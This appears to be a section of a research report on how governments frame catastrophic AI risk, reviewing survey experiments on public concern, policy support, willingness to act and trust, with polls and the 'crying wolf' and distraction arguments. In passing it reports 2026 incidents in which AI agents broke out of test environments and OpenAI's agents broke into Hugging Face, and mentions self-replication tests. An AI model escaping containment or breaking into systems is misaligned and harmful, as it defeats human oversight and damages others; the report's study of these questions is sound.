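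The strongest reason for official framing to depart from the spread of expert opinion is that an unlikely danger can still deserve priority. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of killing ten million people, while cyberattacks on hospitals have a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths from the pathogen and 5,000 from the cyberattacks. A government that gave each danger attention according to how many experts thought it likely would neglect the pathogen. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends setting priorities by combining likelihood and impact.

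This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can make a remote danger look urgent by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm. Estimates of the probability of losing control of AI vary so much that the calculation could support almost any budget. But a government can prioritize an unlikely danger without exaggerating how many experts expect it. A minister could say that most AI researchers think extinction unlikely, that a sizeable minority see a serious chance, and that the government is preparing because nobody could undo the harm. Experiments can test whether the public would trust a minister less for saying this.

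## What framing does to public concern and policy support

Much of the argument over official warnings is about how they affect the public. In 2023, Annex B warned that disproportionate anxiety could stop people adopting AI. Campaigners hope that warnings will build support for stricter rules. Critics fear that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased software and lost jobs. Researchers have tested parts of all three ideas, mainly with survey experiments.

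### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a typical design. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, surveyed 7,867 US adults in 2022 and 2023. Some read a short message about AI and bias, which they had to keep on screen for at least 30 seconds. A control group read nothing. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have been similar in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

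The cause of a change in opinion is much harder to identify without random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among 89 people at the Harvard event, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The most informative finding is that the changes differed by expertise. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

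If a study's control group reads nothing, an apparent effect of a warning may come simply from thinking about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which gave AI experts different texts to read, avoided this problem by having its baseline group read a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

Even a well-designed survey experiment usually shows only a change in what people say a few minutes after reading a message. It can't show whether the change lasts a month or affects a vote. Participants also read the message without interruption or rebuttal, whereas someone listening to a minister on the radio may turn the radio off or hear an opponent next.

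These experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Concern is how likely or serious someone thinks a danger is. Policy support is whether they favour a particular measure, such as a new regulator. Willingness to act is whether they would take a step such as signing a petition. A person can be very worried about AI but oppose regulation because they distrust the government, or favour regulation but never contact a politician about it.

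### Concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of existential-risk messages. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose would be similar across groups.

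The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The correction is important because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to produce three or four positive results at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

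It is hard to tell from "0.28 on a five-point scale" how many people changed their minds. Suppose 100 people would answer as follows without seeing a headline:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

In this invented example, 40 of 100 people start with a high rating of 4 or 5. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people each moving up one step. If they come evenly from the 85 people who can still move up, about ten go from 3 to 4, and the share of high ratings rises by about 10 percentage points, to 50 per cent. The same average rise would increase the share by 28 points if all 28 people started at 3, and not at all if they all started at 1 or 2. Ten points is a reasonable middle estimate for these figures.

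*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford, with funding from Lightspeed Grants. She divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised concern the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6.

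Frightening texts can also affect views that their writers may not want to change. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe AI risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. British governments have offered testing more consistently than any other remedy since 2023, so a minister who frightens people about AI may also weaken their faith in that remedy.

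The evidence for both changes was very strong. Hou and colleagues calculated that their data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This figure, a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence that views changed, not how much they changed. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet's subject. The group was small and answered different questions about control before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect. The study also had no comparison group that read something else.

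The main part of the same study bears on the dispute over words such as "rogue". Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people neutral descriptions of AI systems, either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). In the combined results for chatbots and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. None of the texts described an agent breaking into a company, and hearing "rogue" every week for a year might have an effect that one reading does not. Still, the subject of a text seems to matter more than whether it describes software as if it were a person. The US National Science Foundation and the South Korean science ministry funded the study.

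### Support for policies

A single sentence about extinction has little effect on support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence that began "Some say" and ended by warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who saw it, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not. Many official warnings similarly attribute the claim of danger to unnamed people without elaborating.

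Longer texts have larger effects. A 2025 experiment in *Science Communication*, funded by Georgia State University, surveyed 3,165 American adults. All of them read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. The article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, equivalent to 21 people in 100 moving up one point. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 and had no clear effect on support for regulation.

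The experiment shows little about catastrophe because its article on risks was about harms such as medical errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may have differed in how carefully they read. The published text also gives identical figures for support for AI development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

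The result for benefits suggests that ministers could promote AI without turning people against rules for it. But in a test with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, while negative ones raised support for regulation. Perhaps people give up a rule more readily when a message addresses the specific harm the rule would prevent.

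Whether fear or hope builds more support for policies on catastrophic AI risk seems to depend on the policy. All three of Roniger's articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance, so her study doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article, plausibly because a pause appeals to people who think the danger is close, even if they doubt that regulation works.

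Roniger's analysis supports this explanation, since people who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to favour it. But she randomly assigned articles, not feelings or beliefs, so this part of her study shows only a correlation. She used one article for each tone, and a reader on the forum where she posted her results pointed out that other differences between the articles could explain what she found. She acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

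Warnings may do little to increase support for rules that are already popular. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so a message could raise support by at most 14 points. *UK Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that people chose safety over economic opportunity on all six policy questions, including independent oversight and child safety.

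People can also support these rules without fearing catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, reports that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation. This doesn't establish that greater fear produces more support, because those beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and people who like regulation in general may be more inclined to see risks. The same researchers also ran an experiment in which people compared AI policies with randomly varied features. On average, participants preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones.

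### Willingness to act

The strongest evidence against extinction messages concerns whether they move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

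Framing AI risk around weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. This is an important exception, because an AI-designed pathogen could kill millions. People responded less to the idea of extinction than to a catastrophe involving a familiar weapon, which may be another reason governments find it easier to talk about misuse than loss of control.

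The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it only ranks the messages against one another. There was no control group and nobody had to sign anything, so the test can't show whether a message would persuade people to act who otherwise would not. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to discuss a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A different sentence about extinction might also have done better.

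Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to play it down. They did have a theory that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that affect them personally. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

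They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, apart from a peak when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. The Bletchley summit had little effect. Many more searches, including for "AI regulation", followed news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Search data don't show why people searched, but they are rare evidence of how the public responded to a government's own campaign.

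These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi and of Roniger, who compared a warning with no warning. Suppose 2 people in 100 would sign a petition without any message, 5 would sign after a warning about extinction and 8 after one about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction warning increased signing, while a ranking of the two warnings would put it last. The table shows how few of the studies measured the same outcome.

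| Study | Concern | Support for a policy | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential disaster seems more possible | Measured in one experiment; no results in the article | Asked about a petition; no results in the article |
| Roniger | Fear raises it most | All articles help regulation; fear does most for a pause | Fear and hope slightly raise intentions to read and talk about AI |
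| *Science Communication* experiment | Article on risks worsens expectations of AI | Small rise for federal regulation | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Worse view of AI's effect on society; unclear for loss of control | Not measured | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Existential risk is the weakest of six themes |

Which column matters depends on who is speaking. A campaign group needs people to act, but a safety institute that wants the public to understand loss of control has no reason to switch to talking about children just because that theme produces more petitions.

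The ranking also predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made catastrophic risk easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. To find a persuasive case for safety rules, the consultancy measured how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts. The first round's script supported fears of catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which fairly often convinced liberals but not conservatives. The second round's script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

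Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted prominent people, the method that failed with conservatives. A plain account of an incident might persuade more people, but focus groups are too small to measure how many more. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing" and acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. First-round participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident was not necessary to win support for those policies.

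### National security and the race with China

Governments often present AI as a matter of security or competition, but few experiments have tested these frames. The largest effect comes from a 2015 American experiment reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when the text said they would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. The two versions differed in what the weapons could do as well as what they were for, so some of the 20-point gap may reflect a preference for more effective weapons.

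GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested the race frame more directly, before ChatGPT's release. Americans read one of three short news articles or none. The first quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third added to that warning an appeal to common humanity from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It lowered by 27 per cent agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

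This is weak evidence that the official's message doesn't work, because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The article could only add to that race frame. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both were about catastrophic war. The difference could come from the speaker, the wording or chance.

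GovAI also found almost no relationship between wanting more military AI and wanting cooperation with China, and many people wanted both. A government that talks about winning may therefore not lose much public support for an international agreement. Engagious found something similar in 2026. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

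Recent polls suggest that the public cares about the AI race but does not put it ahead of safety. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, and 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Without randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the question, a poll like this can't show how much the wording affected their answers.

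Experimental work in 2026 has mostly examined related questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, focusing on AI's economic effects. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, uses social media posts and an experiment to argue that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support their own country's. If that is right, framing AI as a race with China could make Americans more suspicious of a Chinese model and more forgiving of an equally dangerous American one.

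### Almost no government messages

Almost none of these experiments used a real government text or presented a government as the speaker. Participants mostly read rewritten headlines, mock news articles, magazine extracts or slogans. GovAI's study is a partial exception because it quoted a national security official, but it did so in a short news article written for the experiment. None of the studies tested the Bletchley Declaration, HCWS314 or the institute's letter to Burnham.

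This gap makes it risky to apply the results to ministers. People may discount a warning from a politician they dislike, or take it more seriously because governments usually reassure. Official texts also combine messages that experimenters test separately, as Sunak did when he both warned and reassured the public in October 2023. Roniger's mixed article, which moved from fear to hope, is probably the closest match to such texts. It raised concern less than the frightening article and more than the hopeful one, so a minister who adds reassurance to a warning should expect it to reduce concern somewhat.

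Most participants were also American. Hoes and Gilardi included 1,500 people in Britain, but this section has no comparable experiment from China, India or Africa, where officials talk about AI quite differently.

### The distraction argument

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract from the harm AI is already doing. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. As an argument about official communication, the complaint runs roughly as follows:

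1. Existential risk from AI is speculative, while harms such as biased decisions and deepfakes are happening now.
2. People who hear prominent warnings of existential risk become less concerned about present harms.
3. Officials who concentrate on existential risk have less time, money and expertise for present harms.
4. Either effect leaves present harms worse than they would otherwise be.
5. So governments should say less about existential risk.

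The experiments test only the claim about public concern, and their results mostly count against it. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, existential headlines slightly increased belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result critics would have predicted, and it narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

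The paper's title, which says that these narratives "do not distract", is therefore a little stronger than the results. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release (2025), where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Concern also differs from attention, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a voter who writes one letter to a politician has to choose a subject. A ranking of priorities would therefore test distraction better than separate ratings. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two experiments, but their published article doesn't report the results.

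It is more plausible that warnings about catastrophic AI risk distract officials from current harms than that they distract the public, because a ministry's staff and budget are limited in a way that concern is not. Surveys of the public cannot test the claim about officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's findings, which do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, argues that resources have not moved away from current harms.

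British experience offers some support to both sides of the debate over whether attention to catastrophic AI risk displaces attention to present harms. The original plan for the Bletchley summit focused on catastrophic risk and left bias to other bodies, which is a clear case of displacement. But the press release on the renamed AI institute left out loss of control as well as bias, so concern about extinction can hardly have displaced bias there.

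Even where attention to present harms has fallen, warnings about existential risk may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation in which ChatGPT increased investment, and that investment made people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

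The premises alone also don't show that governments should say less about extinction. If officials are neglecting present harms, they could hire more staff and keep warning about extinction. Calling a risk speculative doesn't show that it deserves less attention, either. The argument is strongest against a government with a fixed budget that has moved staff from present harms to extinction risk. To show that this had happened, researchers would need records of budgets, staff and parliamentary time from before and after the warnings began, and ideally a comparison with a similar country whose leaders never gave them.

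## What framing does to trust

A warning can make people more worried about AI and more willing to support new rules without making them trust the minister who gave it. Trust matters too, because a government will need people to believe its next statement, perhaps during an emergency.

### What people trust, and whether it deserves trust

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone and accept the risk of being let down. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) uses a common model in which trust depends on how people judge the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether they mean well).

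A reader of the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham could believe the letter's claims and think the institute's directors are honest, but still doubt that the government can do anything about the problem. These are different kinds of trust, and a message can affect one without affecting the others.

| What people trust | Typical survey question | When it deserves trust |
|---|---|---|
| The message | How reliable is this figure? | The claim is accurate and suitably hedged |
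| The body that sends it | How trustworthy are the people responsible? | It reports what it knows, including bad news |
| That body's ability to manage AI | How confident are you that it can regulate AI effectively? | It has the powers, staff and methods to do so |

The last column describes trustworthiness. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the communicator and trust as an act of the receiver. Survey questions measure only how trustworthy someone seems. For example, the reassuring British press release of December 2025 may have won more trust than the AI Security Institute's more cautious report, even though the report was more trustworthy.

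Lower trust can also be an improvement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who saw warnings about using chatbots for health information trusted the chatbots less than the 116 who saw none (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). The warnings helped if people had been relying on chatbots too much.

### How much trust governments start with

Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 55 per cent had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32 per cent did not. Trust was 89 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Greece. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found median trust of 53 per cent in the European Union, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China.

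Americans are more sceptical, and their views depend heavily on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the share of adults with little or no confidence in each body:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
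| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, and distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Which party is in power probably affects this kind of trust much more than a minister's or president's choice of words.

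Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people for the 2026 figures in February, before AI agents broke out of their test environments. Polls taken after the incidents asked different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after the AP-NORC poll ended, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 per cent had a lot.

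Recent figures for scientists are harder to find. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, which put researchers among the most trusted groups. But the question didn't measure trust in them to regulate AI or warn about it. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) also measures confidence in organisations to "develop and use" AI, so its results aren't directly comparable with Pew's. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier surveys in which AI experts and the public differed greatly in how much they trusted governments, technology companies and the military. Officials who mostly meet experts could easily misjudge how the public will receive them.

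Some questions also mix different kinds of trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support AI regulation. The link was considerably weaker when the researchers measured trust with one direct question instead of a broad index, which may also have captured views of the government's competence and power. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is a judgement of the government's performance, and someone who holds it could still believe everything the government publishes.

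### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. The best-known test of this worry is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020). In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

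Readers rated their trust in the single figure at 4.52 on average. The average was 4.31 for the range, a difference that could be due to chance, but fell to 3.51 for the vague statement. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the single figure (4.55) and the range (4.58), but fell to 4.19 with the vague statement.

A combined analysis of four experiments with 4,249 people had similar results. The table shows the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

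| How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, which could be chance |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A *d* of −0.55 means that about 71 per cent of people who saw a single figure would trust it more than the average reader trusted the vague version, compared with half if the vague statement had no effect.

van der Bles and colleagues also tested migration figures, a much more contested subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In a field experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article on unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers chose to answer the survey and already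 rated the statisticians highly, so less trusting people might have reacted differently. Adding only the word "estimated" also cost no trust, but in the online experiments readers did not seem to notice that it signalled uncertainty.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the test in 12 countries with 10,519 people in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10 to 34 per cent. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. A vague statement reduced trust in the number by only 0.26 points and trust in the source by only 0.12, on seven-point scales. A second experiment, in Britain, included forecasts, which are closer to most warnings about AI. Participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and some also saw a range of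 371 to 1,081. The range had no clear effect on trust in the number or the source.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid-19 study in which forecasting deaths as a range lowered general trust in scientists. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which people read about environmental health risks that the government had expressed as ranges. Between 25 and 49 per cent took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

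### What it costs to report disagreement

Official texts on AI more often say that experts disagree than give a range, and saying that experts disagree seems to be riskier. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, sorted by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Messages about conflict among experts or in the evidence produced most of the harmful effects and never had a positive main effect. Messages that gave error ranges or probabilities never had a negative main effect, while those that admitted a gap in knowledge had mixed results.

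The harmful effects in the review included lower credibility, weaker belief in a claim and less willingness to follow advice, so the review isn't purely a study of trust. Its count of significant results also doesn't show how large the effects were. Effects vary by subject as well. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested 2,247 Americans and found that reported disagreement did some harm on climate change but none on food labelling or machinery hazards.

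Saying who disagrees with a claim may help readers decide how much to trust it. Van Antwerpen and colleagues showed three small groups of Australians short articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it "debatable". Readers trusted the first scientist more when the critic worked in a different field. Only the student group gave much weight to a critic's vested interest. If that is typical, a government that quotes an AI company employee can't count on readers to take the employee's shares in the company into account. Every article included a critic, however, so the experiments can't show how much the disagreement itself reduced trust.

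### How far these results apply to AI

These experiments on uncertainty and disagreement covered jobs, migration, disease, climate and other scientific subjects. None tested a government statement about catastrophic AI risk, and there are good reasons to expect different results for one.

Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment with a known method, but expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from near 0% to near 100%. A minister who gave those estimates as a range would make a disagreement among experts look like a measurement, and nobody has tested how readers respond to a range that wide. The speakers also differ, because participants judged unnamed report writers, civil servants and statisticians, whom people probably see as less partisan than a cabinet minister.

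The results apply best to measurements. When the AI Security Institute reports how often models passed a test of self-replication, it could add a range with little apparent loss of trust. The results apply less well to "hypothetical and hotly disputed", the British phrase from 2023, which combines a vague hedge with a report of disagreement. Survey figures would be more precise but would still show that experts disagree, so they might lose some trust too. An honest government should accept that loss, because it is reasonable for readers to become less certain when they learn that experts disagree.

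### Crying wolf

Some people worry that warnings which don't come true will use up the public's trust. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials warn of an AI catastrophe.
2. No catastrophe happens in the period people have in mind.
3. People conclude that the warning was wrong.
4. They therefore believe the next warning less, even if it is better founded.
5. So officials should hold back until the danger is clear.

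Whether people *should* conclude that the warning was wrong depends on the level of risk it stated. Suppose a listener thinks a minister is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist who warns of dangers that don't exist. The minister gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster this year, and nothing happens. A quiet year was 95 per cent likely if the minister was well informed and certain if the minister was an alarmist, so the listener's confidence that the minister is well informed should fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. If the minister had said 90 per cent, it should fall to 9 per cent. When a warning has no number, listeners have to guess the probability, and some will remember "could" as "will".

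Research on disaster warnings gives mixed support to the claim that people stop listening after false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders in South Carolina but came ashore further north. The false alarms had little influence on later decisions to leave. However, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Their study wasn't an experiment, but it measured deaths rather than stated intentions.

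Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people used a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

Tornado warnings cover a specific place and expire within hours, so people can learn how often forecasters are wrong. Warnings about AI are rarer and seldom have a date, so they can rarely be proved wrong on a particular day. This protects officials from an obvious false alarm but also makes it hard for them to show that they were right. And if a warning leads to precautions that work, it looks like a false alarm. The cry-wolf argument is therefore a better reason to state a probability and a time period than to say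 nothing.

### Reassurance followed by an incident

Governments can also lose trust by playing down a risk. In 1990 Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his daughter a beefburger in front of cameras to show that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, since it had believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and the public felt betrayed. Similarly, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that Americans who thought their tornado warning system was inaccurate, whether through false alarms or missed tornadoes, had less trust in the National Weather Service.

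Britain's statements on AI could weaken public trust. The government called loss of control hypothetical in 2023 and reported incidents with AI agents in 2026. Nobody had reported such incidents in 2023, so the earlier description wasn't false, but many people hear "hypothetical" as "it won't happen".

The effect on trust probably depends on what people remember. Many will remember neither Sunak's warning about superintelligence nor his reassurance, but those who recall the warning may think the government saw the problem coming, while those who recall the reassurance may feel misled.

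Narayan took a similar risk when he said that best practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. Readers could take this as a forecast, and OpenAI soon reported another escape. Trump has taken a greater risk, because "hoax" contains no hedge he could point to after a serious incident.

A government could reduce the danger to trust by saying in advance what would change its mind. It could say, for example, that no model it has tested can copy itself outside a laboratory, that it will repeat the test every six months, and that it will announce any change. If a later result was worse, the government would be keeping its word by announcing it, whereas without that commitment the announcement might look like a reversal. This seems likely to protect trust, but it is inferred from other subjects and has not been tested.

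### The study that nobody has done

No study considered here measured trust before and after a government published a real statement about catastrophic AI risk. The polls of February and September 2026 can't substitute for such a study because they used different questions and different respondents. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) had already identified the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a critical gap in research on public opinion.

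A good study would start interviewing people before the government made a statement. Researchers could recruit several thousand people in Britain and interview a random group of them each day, asking separately about the message, the sender and the government's ability to manage AI. When the AI Security Institute published a report, they could compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. They should also ask about trust in the government on an unrelated subject, such as hospitals, because a scandal or a budget in the same week could change every answer.

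This would measure the effect of publication, including news coverage, but not the effect of particular words. To test wording, the researchers could randomly assign participants to read the original text, a version with numerical ranges, a version that reports disagreement or a more reassuring version. They could also randomly vary whether a minister or a scientist appears as the author. They would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one vague statements have on trust in the source (a *d* of 0.21). For an effect half that size, they would need more than 1,400 in each group.

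Researchers could test the effect of sequence by showing the same people a report of a real incident months later and checking whether those who had read the reassurance lost more trust than those who had read the warning. They should also include an official claim that overstates the evidence, such as the December 2025 press release, alongside the more careful original. If a framing increases trust in both claims, it has made the government more persuasive without helping people judge when to believe it.
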